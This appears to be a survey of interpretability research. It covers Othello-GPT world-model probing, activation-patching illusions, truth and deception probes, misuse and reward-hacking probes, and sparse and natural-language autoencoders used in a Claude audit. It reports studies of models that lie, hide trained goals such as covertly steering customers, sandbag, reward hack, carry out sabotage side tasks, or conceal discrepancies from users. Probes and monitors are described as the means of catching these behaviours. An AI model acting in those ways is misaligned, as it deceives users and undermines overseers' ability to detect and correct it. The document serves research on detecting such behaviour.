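A board game avoids many of these difficulties, because the researcher knows the complete state of the game and can calculate exactly what should change after an edit. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of the discs already on the board, which may have changed several times.

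Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The network received each game as a list of squares, such as C5 and D6, with no rules or picture of the board, and learned to predict the next square. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. To check whether it had memorised games, they trained another copy without any games that opened with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. This copy's error rate on ordinary games was still 0.02 per cent.

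They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20 per cent of squares at every layer, and did little better than linear probes trained on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer were wrong on 1.7 per cent of squares at the best layer, compared with about 26 per cent on the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board in a non-linear form.

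To test whether the model used this representation, they changed the colour of one disc in the activations and left the list of moves unchanged. They adjusted the activation at the last move by gradient descent until the probe reported the new colour. Changing a single layer was not enough. In one example, the next layer restored the original colour, presumably because the network could still compute it from earlier moves, so they repeated the edit in each later layer.

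The researchers compared the N legal moves on the edited board with the network's top N predictions, counting both the illegal moves it predicted and the legal ones it missed. Without an edit to the activations, the network made 2.68 errors on average, because it predicted moves for the real board. The edit reduced this to 0.12. On boards that no legal game could produce, the edit reduced errors from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have memorised the correct moves for those boards, so it must have been applying something close to the rules of the game to the edited board.

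In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the representation is linear after all. The network codes each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified 99.6 per cent of squares correctly at its best layer, while one for "black", "white" and "empty" managed about 75 per cent.

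The earlier example of a non-linear probe illustrates the difference. Let the first number be 1 if a disc is "mine" and the second be 1 if it is black's turn, with each 0 otherwise. A disc is then black at (1, 1) and (0, 0), and white at (1, 0) and (0, 1). No straight line separates the black points from the white ones, but "mine" can be read from the first number alone. Li and colleagues' linear probes failed because they were trained to identify discs as black or white, a distinction that suits human observers better than the network. The network plays both sides, and the same rules apply to "mine" and "yours" whichever colour is moving.

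The linear probes also made the edits much simpler. Instead of using gradient descent, Nanda and colleagues added one vector in the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the residual stream at each layer. When they changed a disc's colour, errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, slightly lower than with the non-linear method. When they removed a disc, errors fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

They could also explain part of how the network computes the board. In the first layer, attention heads copy information about which squares players have already used. A probe for whether a square was empty was 76.8 per cent accurate before those heads and 98.9 per cent accurate after them. Some heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, which fits a board coded as "mine" and "yours".

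However, the board does not explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network may use simpler rules late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. But editing the board after move 30 still reduced errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network may get a quick answer from simple rules and then refine it using the board.

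Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the probing to seven language models trained on Othello, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They recovered the layout of the board without supervision, with up to 99 per cent accuracy, and found that the models had learned similar features. This makes it unlikely that the original finding was peculiar to one small network. The edits to Othello-GPT are still more direct evidence that a network uses its representation of the board to choose moves.

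### Pathways the model does not normally use

An edit can have the expected effect and still mislead researchers about what the model uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that patching a direction may activate a dormant pathway, a route to the output that the model doesn't use when it runs normally.

A toy network shows how this works. Given an input x, it computes three numbers and an output y:

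h = (x, 0, x), y = 2h₂ + h₃.

The output always equals x, and h₃ carries it there. The output ignores h₁, and h₂ would affect it but is always 0. Now take the direction v = (1, 1, 0). It is a perfect probe for x, because v · h = x. For an input of 1, the activation is (1, 0, 1), and for an input of 3 it is (3, 0, 3). Patching along v from the second run into the first gives

(1, 0, 1) + ((3 − 1) / 2)(1, 1, 0) = (2, 1, 1),

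and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. This is the output for an input of 3, so v passes both the probing test and the patching test. But h₃, the only number that normally carries the input to the output, hasn't changed. The patch read the input from h₁, which has no effect on the output, and wrote it into h₂, which normally carries nothing.

Makelov and colleagues found this effect in language models too. Their tasks included recalling facts and naming the recipient to complete a sentence in which one person gives something to another. They conclude that a change in the output is not enough to show that a direction carries the property. They don't reject patching along directions in general, though, and they present a case in which earlier work on the model's mechanism supports the direction.

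Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers explanations that most researchers would find intuitive and desirable. They attribute the illusions observed in real models to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

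The difficulty is partly that there is no simple test for a dormant pathway. Patching the three numbers separately helps in the toy network, because patching h₁ or h₂ alone has no effect, while patching h₃ alone changes the output to 3. But the same test can miss a representation that the network uses. Suppose a network stores a yes-or-no property z (1 for yes, 0 for no) twice, as h = (z, z), and its output is ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1), which equals z. Patching either number alone from a "yes" run into a "no" run leaves the output at 0, so neither seems to matter, although the network uses both.

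A more informative test is whether the edited activation resembles those the model normally produces. The patch along v created (2, 1, 1), but h₂ is never 1 in a normal run. Patching along (1, 0, 1) instead gives (3, 0, 3), the activation for an input of 3. How the researcher finds the direction also matters. A search for directions that change the output could find v, but a probe trained to predict x, with a penalty on large weights, would give h₂ no weight because h₂ never varies.

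The objection therefore applies less strongly to the Othello results. Nanda and colleagues fitted their directions to the state of the board, without using the network's moves, and the edits then changed the moves as the rules of Othello required. This result doesn't rule out a dormant pathway, since no number in a real network is likely to be perfectly constant. But such a pathway would have to reproduce the correct legal moves across a thousand test cases.

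### What it takes to represent a property

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Harding (2023) proposes three criteria for saying that a model's activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. The last criterion separates representation from correlation. If the activations represent the property wrongly, the model should behave as if the wrong value were true.

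A probe tests whether a model's activations contain a piece of information, and erasing that information tests whether the model uses it. Steering and patching can test for misrepresentation, because they can give the activations a specific false value, whereas erasure only removes the true one.

Othello-GPT's representation of discs as "mine" and "yours" meets all three criteria. A linear probe reads it almost perfectly, and editing it changes the predicted moves. After an edit, the activations represent a disc as belonging to the wrong player, and the network predicts moves that would be legal if the disc did belong to that player.

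BERT's final activations fail the test for representing the starts of phrases, at least when BERT predicts visible words. A probe can find the starts of phrases, so the activations carry the information. But erasing it doesn't reduce the accuracy of BERT's predictions, so there is no evidence that BERT uses it. If BERT doesn't use the information, a false phrase boundary can't mislead it. When BERT predicts hidden words, erasing phrase boundaries does slightly reduce its accuracy. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in an earlier layer. A claim that a model represents a property therefore has to specify both the layer and the task.

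## Probes for truth, deception and misuse

Developers want to know when a chatbot lies or helps someone commit a crime, and probes let them look for signs of either using little compute. In the Othello experiments, researchers could check the probe against the real board. Nobody has a similar record of a model's beliefs or intentions, so disagreements about these probes are often about what the training labels mean.

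These probes may target the truth of a statement, the model's belief, an intent to deceive, or a harmful request. A statement is true if it matches the facts, whatever the model believes. Belief is harder to define. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues count a model as believing what its ordinary assistant persona consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. A model intends to deceive if it tries to make someone accept something it believes is false. A request is harmful if granting it would help someone do damage, even if the model's response is completely honest.

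Suppose a user asks a model to name the capital of Australia, which is Canberra.

| Situation | Reply | True? | Believed? | Meant to deceive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model knows the capital and answers honestly | "Canberra" | Yes | Yes | No |
| The model knows the capital and follows an instruction to lie | "Sydney" | No | No | Yes |
| The model thinks it is Sydney and answers honestly | "Sydney" | No | Yes | No |
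| The model thinks it is Sydney and follows an instruction to lie | "Canberra" | Yes | No | Yes |
| The model knows the capital and tries to mislead | "Sydney is the largest city" | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In a dataset that contains only honest correct answers and successful lies, every false reply is also one that the model disbelieves and gives in order to deceive. A truth probe would therefore get a perfect score as a lie detector, and so would a probe that only detected whether the prompt contained an instruction to lie. A dataset can separate truth from belief by including honest mistakes, and belief from intent by including true statements meant to mislead.

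*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* tested probes on Google's Gemma 3 models, prompting each model to answer 1,000 factual questions either honestly or falsely. In 29 to 41 per cent of the cases labelled deceptive, the model seems to have given the correct answer anyway. With Gemma 3 4B, the probe's AUROC was 0.998 when the model gave a false answer as instructed and 0.999 when it answered correctly despite the instruction. The probe therefore detected the instruction, or perhaps an intention to follow it, and could not distinguish false answers from correct ones.

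### Truth directions and their critics

Burns and colleagues (2022) looked for truth without using any labels. They relied on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false. If a probe gives a statement the probability p₊ of being true and gives its negation p₋, training minimises

(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term of the loss is zero when the two probabilities sum to one, and the second penalizes the probe for outputting 0.5 on every input. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.9 give 1.45.

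However, properties other than truth also switch between a statement and its negation, such as whether a flat-earther would agree with it. A probe for that property could have an equally low loss. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) cites later work by Farquhar and colleagues showing that unsupervised methods of this kind often find prominent features other than truth.

Marks and Tegmark (2023) used statements labelled true or false and found linear structure in language models' activations that separated the two across several datasets. They also considered whether a probe might only be tracking how probable the text is, since true statements are often more likely to appear in writing.

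The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann tested a truth probe by Azaria and Mitchell and found that it misclassified negated versions of the statements it was trained on, as Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) recount in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. Levinstein and Herrmann also argued that even if language models have beliefs, methods like these are unlikely to identify them.

Bürger and colleagues (2024) offered an explanation for the failure on negations: models represent truth along two dimensions, one of which reverses when a statement is negated. For example, let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, let n be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one, and suppose the activation is (t, 2tn). True affirmative statements are then at (1, 2) and false ones at (−1, −2), so a difference-of-means probe trained on them uses the direction (2, 4). A true negated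 statement, at (1, −2), scores 2 − 8 = −6, and a false one scores 6, so the probe gets every negated statement wrong. If the training data include both kinds of statement in equal numbers, the second dimension averages out, and the probe uses only the first and works on both kinds.

Researchers could fix the problem with negation by varying the training data because they had noticed it. A probe can still rely on any other correlation that its training data leave intact. Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes for truth, lying and deception on three such correlations. In one test, the model had to answer a question such as "What is 7 + 6?" in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke the formatting rule, while the wrong answer, "[11]", followed it. A second test made false answers more probable than true ones, and a third gave the model a persona with a false private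 belief. All eight probes failed at least one test.

They also asked three models to play 15 characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. Many of the probes failed to separate these characters' false answers from correct ones, especially when both kinds of answer followed the same character prompt. A new linear probe was trained on a combination of elementary facts and answers that conflicted with instructions. It passed all three confounder tests and did best overall on the characters. These tests rule out only three specific correlations, but the result shows that better training data can remove known shortcuts without a more complicated probe.

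When a model plays a role, what counts as a lie is also partly the researcher's choice. If the model says in character that the Earth is flat, it contradicts what it says as an assistant but agrees with the character. Von Klinski and colleagues count this as a lie because users see the same false content either way, but a researcher interested in intent might count it as acting.

### From false statements to deception

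Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on intent instead of truth. As Natarajan and colleagues describe the method, the researcher enters the same factual statement as the model's reply to two prompts, one telling the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive one. A logistic regression learns to tell from the residual stream which prompt preceded the statement. The probe is not given the last five tokens of the statement, so it has to distinguish the prompts before the statement turns out to be true or false.

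Although the training statements were simple, the probe had AUROCs above 0.96 in tests where models hid insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. It also reportedly caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive replies at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found a discrepancy in the released code for setting the threshold, and correcting it lowered the share caught to 73.2 per cent. The correction affects how well the probe would work as an alarm, but not its AUROCs. Parrack and colleagues found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play as deception.

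In 2026, researchers tested how well deception probes work on answers unlike their training data. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* changed the style of the answers and the kind of lie. Natarajan and colleagues tested probes on ten deception datasets. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars trained a probe on role-play and tested it on other situations, including sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). The scores below are AUROCs.

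| Change | Model | Trained and tested on the same kind of data | Tested on a different kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers to eight other styles (*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*) | Gemma 3 27B | 0.993 | 0.485 on average |
| Instructed lies to answers that contradict the model's beliefs (*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*) | Gemma 3 27B | 1.000 | 0.147 |
| Generic honesty prompts to ten deception datasets (Natarajan and colleagues) | Gemma 2 9B | At least 0.993 on nine of the ten | 0.689 on average |
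| Role-play to sandbagging (Yoo and Skapars) | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.869 | 0.606 |

The probe scored 0.147, much worse than guessing. It ranked honest answers above deceptive ones 85 per cent of the time, so whatever distinguished the two classes in training must have been reversed in the test.

The high scores on familiar data show that the activations usually contain enough information to detect the deception. Finding a direction that works in other settings is harder. Yoo and Skapars re-expressed the activations as principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the training activations vary along them. They then searched for components that helped detect sandbagging, while still fitting the probe's weights on role-play alone. With about 14 components, AUROC rose from 0.606 to 0.832. This search used labelled examples of sandbagging, so it shows only what is possible.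 When a language model chose components by describing what each seemed to represent, AUROC reached 0.662 on sandbagging and rose from 0.706 to 0.881 on a test about reporting insider trading.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different prompts, facts, layers and tokens, and found that the choice of training prompts explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in performance. On Llama 3.3 70B the figure was 71.0 per cent. They then wrote prompts for particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure. The best single probe raised the average AUROC on the ten datasets only from 0.689 to 0.721, while choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797. On a set of known facts that the model denied under pressure, the AUROC rose from 0.374 to 0.697.

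However, the figure of 0.797 is optimistic because the researchers chose the probes after seeing the test scores. Their experiments on synthetic data suggest that specialised probes often help when the kind of deception is known in advance. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that organisations should decide which kind of deception worries them most and train a probe to detect it. Such a probe would be less useful against unexpected kinds of deception.

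### Four explanations for the failures

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* tested four accounts of how models might encode deception. Each makes different predictions about when probes should fail.

The experiments found no single direction that works for every kind of deception. The transfer results are good evidence that there isn't one, since a probe trained on one kind should otherwise work on the others. The paper also found that a probe using only the first principal component had an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.80, compared with more than 0.90 when it used five. This is weaker evidence, because the first component is the direction of greatest variation, which may have nothing to do with deception. An ordinary logistic regression also uses only one direction, and it scored at least 0.998 on the same data, so one direction is enough to detect one kind of instructed lie.

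Alternatively, different kinds of deception might have different directions within a small subspace. The paper calls this hypothesis weakly supported because probes improved as they used more components, but a statistical test found no significant subspace. The test measured the variation in a set of differences between activations, then compared it with the variation after randomly flipping the differences' signs. But flipping a difference from (2, 1) to (−2, −1) does not change its squared size along any direction, so the total along each direction also stays the same. The test therefore seems unable to detect a subspace even if there is one, and its negative result is little evidence against this hypothesis.

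A third possibility is that deception directions form a cone, in which the opposite of a deception direction is not itself one. The planned tests for a cone depended on first finding a significant subspace, so this explanation remains open.

The probes might also be detecting uncertainty, since earlier work had found that models spread their predictions over more tokens when they lie. The paper measured this spread, or entropy, with the logit lens. The absolute correlation between entropy and the probe's score never exceeded 0.454, and correcting for entropy lowered AUROC by at most 0.004 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This is strong evidence that uncertainty is not the main explanation, at least for these datasets and this measure.

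Narrow training data also causes probes to fail. A model told to lie in plain prose may write slightly differently from one told to be honest, and an instruction to answer like a pirate can hide that difference. The average AUROC across the eight styles was 0.652 for the model with 1 billion weights, 0.759 for 4 billion, 0.609 for 12 billion and 0.485 for 27 billion. The paper suggests that larger models did worse because they followed the style instructions more faithfully.

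To test this explanation, it added pirate, formal, robotic and poetic answers to the training data. The new probes were then tested on Shakespearean, childlike, slang and sarcastic answers. For Gemma 3 27B, the results on these four new styles were:

| Training data | Layer | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 27 | 0.485 |
| Plain answers | 34 | 0.921 |
| Plain answers and four other styles | 34 | 0.983 |

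The paper credits the varied training data for the probe's recovery from near-chance to near-perfect detection. But most of the improvement came with the change of layer, and the extra styles added only 0.062. They may also have helped indirectly, because the layer was chosen again during that experiment. On Gemma 3 4B, the extra styles raised AUROC on the new styles from 0.916 to 0.979. These gains are useful, but they don't show what the probe detects, because varied styles can make it better at recognising an instruction to lie without teaching it to recognise a lie.

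Nyoma's results have the same weakness. A probe trained on a small Qwen model's lies about geography had an AUROC of 1.0 on lies about science and history. But all the lies came from the same role-play template and the honest answers came from short, direct questions, so the probe may have detected the template rather than the lying.

### Lies that the text cannot reveal

A model might also acquire a hidden aim in training and deny it when asked, even when the prompt doesn't tell it to lie. Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute studied this with 13 model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a known trait. They first checked that the models believed what they denied. For example, one model used feminine word endings when translating a user's message into French and wrote in its reasoning that the user was female, but denied knowing the user's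 gender when the user asked.

Prompted lies were easier to detect than these trained ones. Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion weights, all four detectors tended to do better on prompted lies as the models became more capable. On the model organisms, the balanced accuracy of the two probes and a classifier based on answer probabilities fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of lies and of honest answers classified correctly, and guessing gives 0.5. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had used that reasoning to verify the beliefs.

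A reply such as "I do not know the answer" is a lie only if the model knows the answer, so a lie and an honest reply can have the same wording. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, studied replies like this to hazardous questions. A standard probe on layer 20 of Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.12 on this dataset. They built another direction by comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could, each followed by the same scripted denial. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on a fourth. At thresholds that flagged 1 per cent of a dataset's honest answers, none of the six detectors tested caught as many as half of the lies on any model.

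*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, October 2026) reported much better results. It targeted knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model believes to be false, and avoided judging intent. The paper calls a falsehood contextual if the transcript alone reveals it, as when a tool reports that a test failed and the model tells the user it passed. An introspective falsehood, such as the denial of a hidden goal, can be identified only with further knowledge about the model.

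Contextual falsehoods are much easier to label, so the researchers trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, about half of which contain one. The probes ranged from linear ones to a small transformer that reads six layers and many tokens at once. Many of the transcripts end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply. When using a probe, the researchers could score a conversation once with "Yes" as the reply and once with "No", then take the difference. This cancels anything in the conversation that raises both scores equally.

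They first tested the probes on agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks. In some runs, the instructions included a harmful side task that the user had not requested. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 in one set of environments and 0.980 in another, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best language-model monitor. The difference was larger at a strict threshold that flagged 1 per cent of harmless steps. On Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe then caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the side task began than a monitor based on Kimi K3. However, the monitors could not read the agent's written reasoning, and several commercial models were hard to compare because their services blocked many requests. These results are strong evidence that probes can detect instructed sabotage, but they do not show how well probes would detect a side task that an agent chose for itself.

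For introspective falsehoods, the researchers established what a model believed by using multiple-choice questions that it had answered the same way ten times out of ten. They then gave it a hint towards another answer, and if it changed its answer, they counted the new one as a falsehood. The probe built as a small transformer scored close to the maximum on Qwen models with 9 billion weights or more, although it was trained on contextual falsehoods. A much simpler method also scored close to the maximum on the larger models. The researchers asked the model whether it would have given the same answer without help, then compared its probabilities for "Yes" and "No". The probe had a clearer advantage on some of the smaller models.

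They also tested seven of Cooney and colleagues' model organisms and one of their own. The probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 on two trained to believe they knew the user's gender, and 0.63 on one trained to underperform at mathematics. The median was 0.908, slightly below the 0.913 from the model's own answer probabilities. A hidden goal can therefore be detectable even when the probe adds little to those probabilities.

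The contrast with Cooney and colleagues' results comes partly from the larger training set and new probes, but the evaluations also differ. Balanced accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on the threshold. Hollinsworth and colleagues also kept only the lies that a monitor could recognise from the model's written reasoning, which may have removed harder cases.

A model may not hold the same beliefs in every context. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their own model organism to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to behave normally with free users. The probe detected its denials of this goal to enterprise customers almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.997. When the model gave the same denial to free users, AUROC was 0.75, and at a threshold with 2 per cent false alarms the probe detected only 2 per cent of the denials. They suggest that the persona shown to free users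 may not "believe" that it has the goal. If so, the probe correctly did not flag these denials as lies, but an auditor who tested only the free version would still miss the goal.

### Monitoring requests to Gemini

Researchers can build a probe for harmful requests without knowing what the model believes, because experts can usually label a request from its text. A language model can also classify the text, so a probe is useful mainly if it takes less compute. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared probes with language models at detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, using activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash for the probes. They selected the attention probe with ten-token windows, which had missed few attacks in long texts.

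The comparison includes harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as how a historical data breach happened. The overall error gives false alarms on ordinary requests ten times the weight of missed attacks, since most users are not attackers. False alarms on the harmless security questions count less than either.

| Classifier | Attacks over several messages missed | Harmless security questions flagged | Other harmless requests flagged | Overall error |
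|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.51% | 14.09% | 0.3% | 2.04% |
| Kramár and colleagues' selected probe | 26.25% | 6.71% | 0.7% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.41% | 25.50% | 0.7% | 3.71% |
| Linear probe, mean pooling | 63.32% | 11.41% | 1.05% | 6.18% |

The selected probe had a slightly higher overall error than Gemini 2.5 Flash but cost less than 1/10,000 as much to run, because the chatbot computes the activations anyway. The probe missed more attacks that developed over several messages but flagged fewer harmless security questions. The best type of probe had less than half the error of a linear probe, while choosing the best of 100 random seeds usually reduced the error only slightly. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to write and improve programs, designed a probe that performed about as well as the selected one.

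Even a low false-alarm rate can be a problem when attacks are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack. A classifier that flags 0.7 per cent of harmless requests and misses 8.58 per cent of attacks, as the selected probe did on short ones, would flag about 77 harmless requests for every attack it caught.

Kramár and colleagues therefore combined the probe with a language model. The probe accepts requests with very low scores and flags those with very high ones, and the language model decides the rest. Sending 8 per cent of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either classifier alone. One version cost about one-fiftieth as much as using Flash for everything. The error estimates are uncertain enough that many of the combinations may be equally good, but the saving is large.

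These findings informed the misuse probes that Google DeepMind has deployed in versions of Gemini available to users. This is good evidence that probes are accurate enough, and need little enough compute, for use in a real product. But outsiders can't repeat the main tests because Gemini's activations are not public.

### Reward hacking

Developers often train agents by rewarding them when an automatic check finds that they have completed a task. Reward hacking means passing the check without doing what the developer wanted, for instance by copying an answer key instead of solving the problem.

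Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026) reports reward hacking in 50 to 96 per cent of runs by three leading open-weight models on three common benchmarks. A narrower definition would give lower rates, because the count includes cases where a model reasoned about hidden tests or reproduced a solution from memory after being told to solve the problem itself.

The researchers used a difference of means on simple synthetic code examples to find a direction associated with reward hacking. To see what the direction represented, they searched internet text for the passages that activated it most strongly. One passage was about computers designed to do well on speed tests but not in ordinary use, and another was about a program that hid information to cheat at an image task. Goodfire reports that probes for this signal generalize well beyond their training data and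 catch cases that language models miss when reading an agent's written reasoning.

The passages suggest that the direction responds to the idea of gaming a measure, rather than only to some feature of code. They don't show that a model "knows" it is cheating, since a model can process a description of cheating without cheating. Goodfire sells tools for examining models' internals, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

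Two other papers study similar signals. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* uses a sparse autoencoder and linear classifiers to score each token as a model writes. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* combines activation scores with information about the agent's situation and cautions against relying on activations alone. Both used models fine-tuned to encourage reward hacking, so the signals may be stronger than in ordinary models.

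A probe may also be unnecessary when the cheating is easy to see. *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes an arithmetic task with a deliberate bug in the reward checker. Probes on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model detected almost every hack, but so did simple checks of the output, such as searching for particular strings. The model learned only obvious hacks, so the experiment could not test whether probes have an advantage on subtler ones.

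## Models trained to describe activations

A probe needs labels, and a researcher who doesn't know why a model misbehaves may not know which labels to collect. An autoencoder doesn't need labels, because it learns by converting its input into another form and then reconstructing the input from that form. Two kinds are trained on activations. A sparse autoencoder converts an activation into a long list of numbers, most of them zero, and a natural language autoencoder converts it into English.

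### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation a by a sum of learned directions:

â = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_n d_n.

The directions d and the constant b are the same for every text. The encoder computes the strengths f, which are zero or positive, from the activation. Each direction with its strength is a feature. In the simplest version, training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_n).

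The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Suppose b is zero and the directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) equals 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or 5 times the third. Both reconstructions are exact, but the strengths add up to 7 in the first and 5 in the second. With λ = 0.1 the losses are 0.7 and 0.5, so training favours the single feature. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the strongest features instead.

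In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out that this objective does not reward features that people can understand. A person or a language model has to name each feature afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it most, and the name can be wrong. In Gemma-2-9B, Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that picked out Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

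Researchers tested whether sparse autoencoders make better probes. For each of 113 datasets, they selected the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression on only those features. They compared these probes with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks on the raw activations. To imitate a researcher choosing among tools, they picked the method that did best on validation data and recorded its AUROC on test data, once with the sparse-autoencoder probes among the options and once without.

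With plenty of balanced data, a sparse-autoencoder probe had the best validation score on 14 datasets, but including these probes among the options slightly lowered the average test result. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder by using as few as two training examples, making one class up to 19 times as common as the other, or flipping up to half of the labels. The sparse-autoencoder probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions. They also tended to do worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 on French translations because the feature did not respond to the French phrase.

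An earlier study at Anthropic reported a slight advantage for sparse autoencoders. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that weak baselines may explain it. Their sparse autoencoder probes beat ordinary last-token probes on 2.2 per cent of datasets when using last-token features, and on 19.6 per cent when using each feature's highest value over the whole text. The second figure fell to 8.7 per cent after they added attention probes to the ordinary methods.

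The features did help expose a flaw in a dataset of human and ChatGPT writing. The best feature responded mainly to punctuation, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. But the researchers could reach the same conclusion by running an ordinary probe over other text and checking which tokens scored highest. These experiments all began with labelled data, so they provide little evidence about how useful sparse autoencoders are to someone who doesn't yet know what to look for.

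### From activations to English and back

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method developed at Anthropic that describes activations in text instead of as a list of features. The method uses two modified copies of the model under study.

The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description of an activation. The prompt contains a placeholder token, and the researchers replace its embedding with the activation, rescaled to a suitable size. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages. The second copy, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It reads the description, and a learned matrix and constant convert its own activation at the last token into an estimate of the original. If h is the original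 activation, z the description and R the reconstructor, the error is

‖h − R(z)‖².

Without initial fine-tuning, the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received a late-layer activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and summarize what a language model would probably be tracking at the end of each. They fine-tuned the verbalizer to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor to produce activations from the summaries. At this stage the reconstructions typically explained 30 to 40 per cent of the variation in activations.

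The two copies then train together. The reconstructor learns by gradient descent on the error. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for a lower error, because the gradient doesn't pass through a choice of words. In the version for open-weight models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation. If three of them have errors of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, training makes the third more likely and the first less likely. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to its original style. The finished autoencoders explained 60 to 80 per cent of the variation.

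Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions on five tasks where they knew in advance what the activations should contain. Results improved during training for all three Claude models, although some gains were small, such as Claude Opus 4.6's rise from 83 to 86 per cent on a classification task. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tasks. The tests therefore show that the descriptions became more informative, but not that they reveal anything beyond the text.

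### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method while checking Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they later found such examples. The case is persuasive because the researchers could check this hypothesis without relying on the descriptions.

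In another test, the model had to calculate a sum with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. It reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that answer. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributes to an output, supported this account.

The researchers also looked for signs that the model recognised safety tests without saying so. They took 50 random tokens from its responses in each transcript, generated a description for each, and had a language model judge whether the description showed awareness of being tested. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one of its descriptions did. Two of the researchers labelled 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judge on 97 per cent of them.

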